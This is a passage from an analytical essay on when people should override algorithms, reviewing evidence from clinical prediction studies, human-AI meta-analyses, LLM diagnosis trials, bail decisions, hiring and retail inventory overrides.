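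A reviewer can reach a very high ratio if checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Fok and Weld give the example of an algorithm that draws a path through a maze. A person can trace the path in seconds, and will reject almost every bad path and almost no good ones. They argue that an AI's explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they make this kind of check possible, and that most of the tasks researchers study, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, don't allow it.

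### Unequal stakes

Suppose missing the disease is ten times as bad as treating a healthy patient. If the algorithm's answer is "no disease" and the doctor suspects otherwise, G is 10 and L is 1, so the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%. She should override the algorithm if she thinks the chance that it is wrong is higher than that, even when she thinks it is probably right.

This reverses the conclusion about the example. Suppose that in all 200 disagreements the doctor suspects disease and the algorithm does not. The reviewer who overrode 100 of them gains 40 × 10 − 60, or 340 units. Overriding all 200 gains 50 × 10 − 150, or 350, because even the objections she did not act on had a 10% chance of being right, just above the threshold. Overriding all 200 is therefore rational here, although it reduces the number of right answers from 900 to 800.

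With the same stakes, an override in the other direction is much harder to justify. If the algorithm's answer is "disease" and the doctor wants to send the patient home, G is 1 and L is 10, so she should be at least 91% sure that the algorithm is wrong. "Better safe than sorry" is an argument against this kind of override, though it supports one that adds caution.

High stakes do not justify every cautious override either. In the earlier example of 1,000 pneumonia patients, 3.6% of the low-risk labels were wrong, which is below the 9% threshold. A doctor would need evidence that multiplies the odds of an error by about 2.7 to justify admitting a patient with that label. The designers may have already set the cutoff for "low risk" with the ten-to-one stakes in mind. If so, a doctor who overrides the label because a death would be much worse than a wasted bed is counting the stakes twice.

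Someone has to decide what the stakes are, and people's choices can reveal how they weigh them. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Another man might choose 5%, which means he treats a missed cancer as 19 times as bad. Djulbegovic and colleagues build such differences into the threshold, so two patients with the same risk can reasonably want different decisions.

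Extra suspicion is sometimes worthwhile only if a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes tests in which language models audited work, half of it flawed. When the auditors also received a detailed record of how the work had been done, they flagged more of it. The share of flawed items they missed fell from 1.4% to zero, but false alarms on good work rose from 39% to 60%. Per 1,000 items, that is 7 more errors caught and 105 more false alarms, so the change is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If 10% of the work were flawed and the rates stayed the same, a missed error would have to do at least 135 times as much harm.

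*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of overrides that remove caution, using past mammograms from about 45,600 women in London. If either the original first reader or a Google AI system had flagged a woman for further tests, pairs of readers could review the case and overrule the flag. Their reviews raised the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared from 88.2% to 96.8%, but lowered the share of cancers flagged from 65.4% to 49.2%. That works out to roughly 3,860 fewer needless recalls and 117 fewer cancers flagged.

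About 97% of the overruled flags were therefore false alarms, which is an impressive record for human judgment. But the overrides were worth making only if losing the chance to find a cancer is less than 33 times as bad as a needless recall, and I doubt everyone would accept that figure. The readers overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI, and 80 of those cancers were found only later, through symptoms or at the next screening round. However, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers could check the location, so recalling these women would not always have found the cancer.

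### When there is no error rate to start from

Without an error rate for cases like the present one, a reviewer cannot calculate whether her objection is strong enough to justify overriding the algorithm. The reviewer in the table objects in the same way at every error rate, but her overrides are right 60% of the time if the algorithm errs in 20% of cases and 6% of the time if it errs in 1%. If she knows only that the error rate is between 1% and 20%, the argument from disagreement gives her no reason to defer.

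An accuracy figure from other cases may be useless. For example, a hospital could not use the pneumonia model's good record to predict what would happen if it sent asthmatics home. A model can also be accurate overall but inaccurate for a small group. If it errs in 10% of all cases but in 60% of cases from one clinic, a reviewer at that clinic should override it whenever she disagrees. This assumes that wrongly overriding the model is as harmful as wrongly accepting its result, and that she is at least as likely to disagree when it is wrong as when it is right.

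*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) proves a related result for a model in which the person and the algorithm may each be better at different kinds of case. If one of them has the lower error rate on every kind, no way of combining their answers in this model can beat it. To improve on the algorithm, a reviewer therefore has to be more accurate than it on some kinds of case and recognize those cases when they come up.

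### How much is surprise worth?

Surprise could help people recognize an algorithm's mistakes. At the child-maltreatment hotline described earlier, a fault caused the system to display some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared calls with the same displayed scores, between 11 and 15. Workers referred for investigation almost 60% of the calls whose correct score was higher than the displayed one, and around 30% of the others. They never saw the correct scores, so they must have used other information about the calls to recognize which were more serious, and their objection to a score was evidence that it was wrong.

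The strength of such evidence depends on how much more often people object to wrong answers than to right ones, and it may also depend on how strongly they object. Suppose our reviewer feels very sure in only 40 of the 200 disagreements, and is right in 28 of those. If she overrides the algorithm only in these 40 cases, she ends with 900 + 28 − 12 = 916 right answers. She corrects fewer errors than she did with 100 overrides, but she now gets more answers right than the algorithm does alone.

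To find out whether a real reviewer can do this, an organization would have to record her answer, and how sure she is of it, before she sees the algorithm's. It would also need to know the true outcome in every case, including the ones she overrode. That is often the hard part, because an override can make it impossible to learn whether the algorithm was right. If a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm rated as safe, nobody will learn whether he would have come to court. If a doctor admits a patient whom the algorithm rated as low-risk and the patient lives, nobody can tell whether the treatment saved her or she never needed it.

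Designers can also choose when the algorithm should give advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, divide the value of a recommendation system into the result of always following its advice and the gain or loss when people depart from it. They ran an online experiment in which each participant made 25 imaginary hiring decisions with help from one of several algorithms. Participants did best with the algorithm designed on the assumption that advice would change their decisions only when they were uncertain. They did better than people without help, and better than the best algorithm did alone.

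## Do people improve on an algorithm when they are shown its answer?

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether predictions about a patient, student or prisoner are better when someone weighs the facts in their head or combines them by a fixed rule. He called the first method clinical prediction and the second statistical prediction. The names refer to how the facts are combined, not where they come from, so a formula can use a clinician's own ratings.

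Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, explain Meehl's two most important conditions for a fair test. The person and the formula must work from the same facts, or the person may win by knowing more. The formula must also normally be tested on cases that weren't used to build it. Meehl's book covered about 20 studies, and in every one the formula won or tied. This surprised many psychologists, who had expected any experienced clinician to beat the formulas.

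To learn whether people improve on a formula when they can see and change its answer, a study has to measure how well people do alone, how well the formula does alone, and how well people do with the formula. A contest between people and the formula leaves out the third measurement.

### Clinicians who saw the rule's result

Lewis Goldberg made all three in the 1960s, using the task mentioned earlier of telling neurotic from psychotic patients by their personality-test profiles. He first worked out a simple rule from one group of patients. It adds the scores on three of the test's scales, subtracts the scores on two others, and labels the patient psychotic if the result is 45 or more. He then tested the rule on 861 new profiles from seven clinical settings, which 29 judges, some highly experienced, also classified. The judges were right 62% of the time on average, and the best judge 67%.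 The rule was right 70% of the time, but in three of the seven settings it did only about as well as the average judge.

Goldberg gave the judges practice profiles with the correct diagnosis attached, but even after thousands of practice judgments none reached 70% accuracy. Then he showed some judges the rule's result for each patient and told them the rule's overall accuracy. Most improved a little, but none matched the rule, so each would have done better by following it every time.

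The rule was wrong for 30 of every 100 patients, which left plenty to correct. At that error rate, the ratio of detections to false alarms described in the previous section has to exceed only 2.3, and no judge's ratio did. However, an answer counted as correct if it matched the hospital's diagnosis, which could itself be mistaken.

Leli and Filskov ran a similar comparison in 1984 with a rule for detecting progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. On new cases the rule was right 83% of the time. Inexperienced clinicians scored 63% alone and 68% when they also saw the rule's result. Experienced clinicians scored 58% alone and 75% with the rule. The experienced group gained more from seeing the rule's result, apparently because they followed it more often, but they still scored 8 points below the rule itself.

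Expertise can also make people less accurate. Dawes and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the winners of baseball's Most Valuable Player award from pairs of candidates. The researchers told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew little about baseball did better than people who knew a lot, apparently because they used the rule more. On average, both groups got fewer right than they would have by always following the rule.

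### Too many exceptions

In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, published in *Science* in 1989, the same three researchers concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a statistical result override it too often, correcting some of its mistakes but overturning more of its right answers. The researchers added that clinicians might gain an advantage by overriding more conservatively, but admitted that nobody had adequately studied the idea. In the 1993 chapter, they again called the number of contexts studied small.

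The chapter also offers a reason why the exceptions turn out badly. Researchers can split a person's judgments into three parts: random variation, the part that a weighted sum of the facts would predict, and whatever else the person does consistently, such as reacting to a particular combination of facts. Intuition should appear in the third part, but in study after study only the second correlated with the real outcomes. A formula already supplies that second part, so a clinician who departs from the formula is mostly adding the other two, which don't help predict the outcome.

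This explanation holds when the person and the formula have the same facts. It doesn't apply to a clinician who knows about a broken leg that isn't among the formula's inputs. Interactions like those described earlier, in which one drug reverses the effect of another, may also exist, but the explanation suggests that people seldom detect them reliably by looking at cases.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, pooled 136 studies of medical and psychological prediction and found that formulas were, on average, about 10% more accurate than people. The difference was similar for the bank loan officers mentioned earlier, who identified 74% of bankruptcies and survivals correctly, compared with 82% for a formula fitted to real bankruptcies.

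Results varied widely around the average. Grove and colleagues found that formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6 to 16%, depending on the method of analysis. In the rest, about half, the two performed about equally well. The formulas' advantage did not depend on the kind of judgment or the judges' experience.

So we can't assume that every formula beats every expert. When the two are equally accurate on a yes-or-no question, each is right in half of their disagreements, so an expert who overrides the formula at random will be as accurate as the formula on average. With even a little skill at choosing when to override, she will be more accurate. These studies compared people with formulas, but most did not test whether anyone had that skill.

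### Newer algorithms

Experiments with all three measurements are now common. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving input from an algorithm.

The experiments measured performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g. It is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A negative value means the combination did worse than what it was compared with.

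| People with AI, compared with | Kind of experiment | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two alone | AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two alone | People better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two alone | Choosing among options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
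| The better of the two alone | Creating text, images and so on | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It fell short when the AI was better than the people, but outperformed both when the people were better than the AI. Campagner and colleagues found the same pattern in their seven clinical studies.

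Part of this pattern follows from the argument from disagreement, which also applies when the person is better than the algorithm. She can reject most of its contrary advice and lose nothing, and she gains every time she correctly accepts it.

People's skill at choosing between their own answer and the algorithm's also seems to matter. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same screen, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and people who saw the AI's answers 69%. When the task was to classify photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and the AI again 73%, but together they reached 90%. The AI was wrong about 27 birds in every 100, so people must have corrected at least 17 of those. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect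 that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer. With fake reviews, people were only slightly better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

The combinations' true shortfall is probably smaller than the table shows, because the better party was picked after the results were in, so its score may partly reflect good luck. The experiments also varied so much that the average is a poor forecast for any particular workplace. The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and choices was statistically significant.

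The studies in the meta-analysis predate most research on generative AI, which produces text and images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, update it using an almost entirely different set of studies, from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it, by 0.53. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, though this could reflect other features of those experiments.

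AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The figure of 0.35 also comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because most studies of generative AI don't test the AI alone. Those studies can show that people improved with AI, but not whether their changes to the AI's answers helped.

### Would practice help?

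People in these experiments had little chance to learn when to trust the algorithm. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis. A typical study gave people about 30 tasks in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave such feedback in any condition.

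The 10 experiments with feedback did somewhat better. The difference was largest among experiments in which the AI explained its answers. In those, people and the AI together beat the better of the two alone by 0.30 with feedback, and fell short of it by 0.31 without feedback. Berger and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. But the interval around the 0.30 runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may have been no gain. Also, no experiment in the set gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others.

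Goldberg's result is a reason for caution, since his judges had a great deal of feedback and still fell short. However, they had practiced making diagnoses, not deciding when to defer to a rule. Few researchers have studied how people learn when to defer. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behavior changes over time. With repeated use, people may learn which outputs to suspect, or they may start accepting everything or ignoring every alert.

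### The right to adjust

A simpler experiment isolates the effect of letting people change an answer. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American high-school students had ranked on a national mathematics test. Each profile listed nine facts, such as family background, favorite subject and region. Participants chose to receive estimates from either a statistical model or another person, knowing that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers selected estimates that were almost the same from both sources for every student.

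All participants were paid for accuracy. Some could use the model's estimate only as it stood, while others could adjust it. The first group chose the model 66% of the time. Letting people adjust the estimate raised this by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but it also made the predictions worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for people who couldn't adjust it.

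A loss of 0.6 percentiles is small, and an organization might accept it if its staff would otherwise refuse to use the model. It is more troubling that participants adjusted badly wrong estimates no more often than better ones, and that their changes were no larger, because catching large errors is the usual argument for keeping a person in charge. Sele and Chugunova defined badly wrong estimates as the worst quarter, which were at least 26 percentiles off. Participants adjusted 60% of these and 64% of the others. Their changes averaged 9.6 percentiles for the bad estimates and 11.3 for the others.

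Participants may have failed because they couldn't tell which estimates were badly wrong. An estimate is likely to be far off when a student did much better or worse than one would expect from the nine facts, and nothing in the profile shows when this has happened. Participants could see whether an estimate looked odd, but in this task a badly wrong estimate could look normal. They were also not experts and received no feedback. A teacher who knew the student might have caught the error, but she would have been using facts that neither the model nor the participants had.

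### Doctors with language models

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, a large language model of the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, along with their usual reference works, and the other half had only the reference works. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the doctor was in.

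The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% over three runs on the same six cases, and its advantage over the unaided doctors could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

Some of the doctors in the trial may never have seen an answer that would have scored 92%. The researchers had carefully refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, whereas the doctors typed whatever they liked into a chatbot. The trial therefore does not establish that the doctors rejected excellent answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review, lists poor prompting, attachment to a first idea and dismissal of correct but contrary suggestions as possible causes, and notes that the trial tested none of them.

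*From Tool to Teammate* (2025) tested a version of GPT-4 designed to make sure that doctors saw its opinion. The model assessed each case separately from the doctor, then wrote a comparison of the two opinions, pointing out where they differed. Doctors using it scored 85% if they saw the model's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources. The model alone scored 90%. The gap between the model alone and the doctors using it was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the doctors' changes improved on the model's score.

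The same was true of treatment decisions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), 92 doctors decided how to manage five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. The three trials suggest that doctors can capture most of a model's advantage if its output reaches them in a usable form. Doctors with the model did not outscore the model itself in any of the trials.

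Other trials lack a clear comparison with the model alone, but they show the benefit depends on who receives the advice and how they receive it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), 68 students worked on cases of joint and immune disease. Those with a language model named the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. Students who have never considered a disease have no firm opinion with which to override the model. For one rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model named the right diagnosis, and none of those without it did.

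In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), 28 doctors diagnosed five cases, saw a model's suggestions and then diagnosed the same cases again. Specialists in blood diseases did significantly better than the other doctors before seeing the suggestions, but not afterward. The study had only seven doctors at each level of experience, so it could have missed a remaining difference. Some of the doctors' improvement may also have come from seeing the cases a second time.

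Results were more mixed on radiology tasks. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) found that physicians who saw a model's standard answer were 5 percentage points more accurate than those without advice, and physicians who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Either difference could be due to chance.

GPT-4 is also an old model now. According to *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), advanced models match or exceed trained physicians on the multiple-choice examinations that certify kidney specialists. If the models do as well with real patients, physicians will find it harder to make useful overrides than they did in the trials with GPT-4.

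### Did the experts lack their usual information?

Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without doctors. Clinicians had already examined the patients, picked out the relevant facts and written them up, so the model only had to reason from the summary. A practicing doctor can also ask another question or notice that the patient is short of breath. Many laboratory studies have the same limitation, because under Meehl's first condition the person gets no more facts than the formula. An expert who does badly in such a study might do well at work.

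Some researchers have compared formulas with experts who had more information. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of parole in Pennsylvania in the late 1970s. Interviewers read each prisoner's file, met him, and rated his risk of future crime. The parole board followed their recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. About a quarter of the released prisoners failed within a year, for example by committing a crime or breaking the terms of parole. None of the interviewers' ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with these outcomes. A formula had a modest correlation of 0.22 using only three facts that the interviewers also had: the type of offense, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules.

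This comparison probably understates the interviewers' skill, because researchers could follow only the prisoners who got parole, and the interviewers had already turned down those they considered the worst risks. But the same pattern appears in other studies. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse against formulas when the evidence included an interview. The pathologists who rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease had the biopsy slides themselves, while the formula had only the features they had coded.

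Dawes tested the value of exceptions more directly when he was on the committee that admitted graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. An earlier study had shown that grades alone predicted success better than the committee did with full applications, so he proposed rejecting everyone below a certain combination of grades and test scores. For a year, he secretly passed along any applicant below the line who seemed to have a special strength. His colleagues did not notice, and they rated none of these applicants high enough to have a chance of admission. For each one, somebody above the line had a comparable strength. The experiment shows that the committee would not have made these exceptions, but it does not show how the applicants would have done as students.

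People who have information an algorithm lacks sometimes predict better than it does. In a 1989 study of intensive care, a specialist who had questioned and examined the patients made better predictions than APACHE-II, a scoring system based on physiological measurements and chronic illness. Another study from the same year found that doctors who saw their patients made more accurate diagnoses than a formula. Dawes and colleagues reply that such results are ambiguous. The doctors may have judged better, or they may only have known more, in which case a formula given the same facts might have beaten them. They report that the next version, APACHE-III, beat such judgments in predicting which patients would leave the hospital alive.

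That reply matters for Meehl's question about how to combine facts, but it matters less to a hospital deciding whether its doctors may override a score. A patient benefits from a correct override whether it came from better judgment or better information about the patient. With APACHE-II, the specialist's objections would have been worth considering. But the study only compared her predictions with the score's. It did not show her the score and let her choose when to reject it.

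## What have overrides done in courts, companies and hospitals?

Records of real decisions are a fairer test of what overrides do in practice than experiments are, because the people in them are professionals doing their usual work with whatever private information the job gives them. But the records seldom include the right answer to each case, which a researcher running an experiment usually knows, and often the decision itself determines whether anyone will ever learn it.

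### The outcomes nobody sees

When a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether he would have stayed out of trouble. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Employers have it too, because they never see how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 80 of the same 100 defendants, including 70 whom both would release. The judge's decisions take effect, so the ten people whom only the algorithm would have released stay in jail. Of the 80 people the judge releases, 12 (15%) miss court or commit a new crime, including nine of the 70 whom the algorithm would also have released. The algorithm's rate would have been 11% (9 in 80) if none of the ten people in jail would have done either, and 24% (19 in 80) if all of them would have. The judge's rate falls between these two, so we can't tell from her records which of them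 chose better.

The gap is just as wide in the bail records that Angelova and colleagues studied, where the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm is 98% if every detained defendant would have behaved well and zero if all of them would have committed misconduct.

### Judges and the algorithm at the same release rate

The city's algorithm gives points for facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges. It converts the points into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention only for defendants with the highest new-arrest score, about 16% of cases. The judge sees both scores in a report that also lists facts the algorithm doesn't use, such as the defendant's address, details of the charge and an officer's remarks about mental illness or threats to a victim. She usually decides from this report before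 the hearing, which is held by video and lasts less than five minutes.

The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

Judges work rotating shifts, so which judge a defendant gets is close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. Strict and lenient judges see the same kinds of defendant, so the people lenient judges release show how those whom strict judges jail would have behaved if released. If a judge releases everybody whose risk score is below a certain cutoff, the misconduct rate among those people is the rate the algorithm would have had with that cutoff. That rate also holds for the other judges' defendants.

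Not every judge releases every defendant, so Angelova and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against that judge's release rate, fitted a straight line and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that if judges released everyone, 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct, compared with 13.8% of those whom the algorithm recommends releasing.

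The judges' release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%, so comparing raw misconduct rates could penalize the lenient ones. Before comparing each judge with the algorithm, the researchers set the algorithm's cutoff so that it released the same share of defendants as the judge did.

In the 2023 working paper, this comparison showed that the judges' choices raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% figures in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, and also find that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

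In the working paper, that last group makes up 69% of judges. Among the people they released, the misconduct rate was higher than 14.7%, the average a court would get if it chose whom to release by lottery, whatever share it let go. Across all judges, the rate was 15.9%.

These averages suggest, oddly, that many of the people in jail would have been safer to release than the people whom judges let go. Judges released 83% of defendants. If 15.9% of those released committed misconduct, and 14.7% of all defendants would have done so if released, then only about 9% of the detained defendants would have. The 9% is very rough, since an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change it by about six points. By the same arithmetic, nearly 20% of the people whom the algorithm recommended detaining would have committed misconduct. Some of the people in jail were there because they couldn't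 pay bail, which the study counts as detention.

Releasing everybody would lower the misconduct rate among released defendants but raise total misconduct from about 13 cases per 100 defendants to nearly 15. Angelova and colleagues estimate that releasing everybody would also free about 1,950 more people a year, who would together gain about $58 million in earnings and benefits. Letting the algorithm choose whom to release, at current release rates, would prevent about 300 offenses a year, a benefit of at least $2.8 million.

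The 69% share of judges has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%. The 90% share is more precise, with a standard error of 6 points. It falls only to 87% if the researchers extend the line no further than the most lenient judge and assume the outcomes least favorable to their conclusion beyond that point. It rises to 95% if they replace the city's simple point system with a more sophisticated model.

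The judges also had unusually little opportunity to collect private information, because they decided from a file, generally without questioning the defendant. A doctor who has examined her patient, or a manager who has interviewed an applicant, may have more to contribute.

### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many judges beat the algorithm more reliably than they could identify which ones did, so they sorted the judges into two broad groups. The weaker group contained judges with at least a 90% chance of being worse than the algorithm, and the stronger group contained everyone else. Misconduct was 3.5 points above the algorithm's rate for the weaker group and 1.5 points below it for the stronger group. Sorting judges by the same results used to compare them tends to exaggerate the difference between groups, but the difference was not all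 luck. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

The stronger judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones. Experience, sex, race, party and a law degree made no detectable difference to which group a judge was in. Only a career in law enforcement did, with former police officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

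Both groups also weighed the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. For example, at any given risk score, both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone who was on probation or parole. The researchers then fitted a model to each group's decisions using only those inputs, much as the studies that Dawes reviewed did with clinicians and graduate students. The two models chose defendants about equally well, and slightly worse than the city's algorithm. But the stronger judges did better than the model of their own decisions, because the other information they used improved their choices, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs, because what they added was mostly noise.

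The reports contain some of that other information. The weaker judges were much less likely than the stronger ones to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, and people about whom an officer had noted an aggravating factor, although both facts did predict misconduct. When Angelova and colleagues asked the judges what mattered in setting bail, the weaker judges gave far more importance than the stronger ones to demographic facts such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

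The groups also attached different conditions to release. At the same risk score, the weaker judges were 10 percentage points more likely to require money. The stronger judges were 9 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If treatment and supervision keep people out of trouble, the stronger judges may have succeeded by preventing misconduct as well as predicting it.

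Weaker and stronger judges also reacted differently to one kind of alarming case. In these cases, the police had arrested a defendant for a homicide, rape or other serious violent crime while he was awaiting trial on an earlier charge. A judge learns almost nothing from such a case about the next, unrelated defendant, and usually she was not the one who released the man. Yet release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, then returned to normal. They fell by 5.6 points among the weaker judges and barely changed among the stronger ones, but each group's figure has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the difference between the groups is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

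### A trial in Wisconsin

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced results more favorable to the judge. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes interim data from 1,891 cases in which a judge either released the arrested person on a signature or required cash bail. In a randomly chosen half, the judge also received the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the person's risks and recommends one of those two options.

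Random assignment partly solves the problem of unseen outcomes. Each half of the cases should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge releases ten more of them in one half, he must have required needless bail from ten fewer there. The researchers can therefore measure the difference in errors between the halves without knowing the total in either.

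The judge went against the algorithm's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised his agreement with it by 5.6 points but did not significantly change his error rate. Following the recommendations alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did. If needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a crime, the judge alone is the better choice. At lower ratios, it is unclear from the data which is better, and the researchers found no ratio that favored the recommendations alone. They also tested Llama 3, an open-source language model that is now several generations old, and it too was less accurate than the judge.

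This result and the bail study's come from different comparisons, so they do not necessarily contradict each other. In Dane County, the researchers tested the recommendations as they stood, and these were harsher than the judge. A harsher rule produces more needless bail even if it ranks defendants by risk as well as the judge does. Angelova and colleagues removed any difference in harshness by moving the algorithm's cutoff. The Wisconsin trial therefore gives the county a good reason not to replace the judge with its present recommendations, but it does not show that he is better at telling risky defendants from safe ones. A separate analysis of his overrides did not show that they were reliably correct.

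The trial also shows that a score may change decisions very little. A review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) of research on pretrial and sentencing decisions concludes that such tools have had a modest effect or none. If judges mostly do what they would have done anyway, a court gets few of the benefits of a good algorithm, as the argument from disagreement implies.

### Hiring against the test

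Companies can learn more about the people they hire than courts do about the people they detain, but they still don't see how rejected applicants would have performed. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) dealt with this by comparing managers. They studied 15 firms that hire low-skilled service workers and had begun giving applicants a job test. According to an earlier draft by Li, Hoffman and Kahn, the firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, so some locations were using it while others were still hiring without it.

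Hoffman and colleagues studied managers who could hire someone with a lower test result ahead of someone with a higher one. Among managers with similar applicant pools, those who appeared to do this more often ended up with worse hires on average. If managers had made exceptions only when they had learned something important about an applicant, perhaps in an interview, those who made the most exceptions would have had the most useful information, and their workers should have been at least as good as other managers' workers.

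The restriction to similar pools matters because a manager with no strong applicants may have to go further down the list. However, the result compares managers, not individual decisions. Some exceptions may have been excellent, and a manager who makes many exceptions may also be worse at training or keeping staff. The result is evidence against giving managers wide discretion, but it can't show which exceptions a firm should have allowed.

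### Merchants and stock

Retailers can run a better experiment by letting people override the algorithm for some products but not others, then comparing the profits. Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) describes one at a car parts retailer. Merchants' overrides of the company's decision tool reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, but they raised profits on products whose sales were still growing and lowered them on mature and declining products.

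A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that merchants' changes raised profits by 4.92% compared with full automation. These merchants changed the sales forecast that went into the inventory algorithm and left the algorithm to decide how much to stock, which may explain the difference. A merchant may know that a part is about to sell well but be poor at working out how many to order for hundreds of stores. Neither experiment compared the two kinds of override directly, so this remains a guess.

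Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's *Web Appendix* gives the details for 17,476 products and 24 merchants. It also works out when changing a forecast makes it more accurate. Let ε be the algorithm's error, meaning its forecast minus the true demand, and let η be the merchant's change. The error of the new forecast is ε + η, and its variance is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

The change always adds its own variance, var(η). It reduces the total only if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low, so that the covariance is negative, and only if this tendency is strong enough:

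cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η).

A merchant whose changes usually go in the right direction can therefore still make forecasts worse if the changes are too large or too erratic. In this experiment, the merchants' changes had a variance of 2,361 and a covariance of −2,065 with the algorithm's errors. Adding the variance to twice the covariance shows that the changes reduced the variance of the forecast errors by about 1,770, so the merchants were contributing real information.

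They did not do so for every product. The table shows the average squared error of the forecasts, scaled by the number of stores.

| Products | Algorithm alone | With merchants' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Higher profit margin | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Lower profit margin | 2.18 | 2.69 |
| Growing sales | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 |

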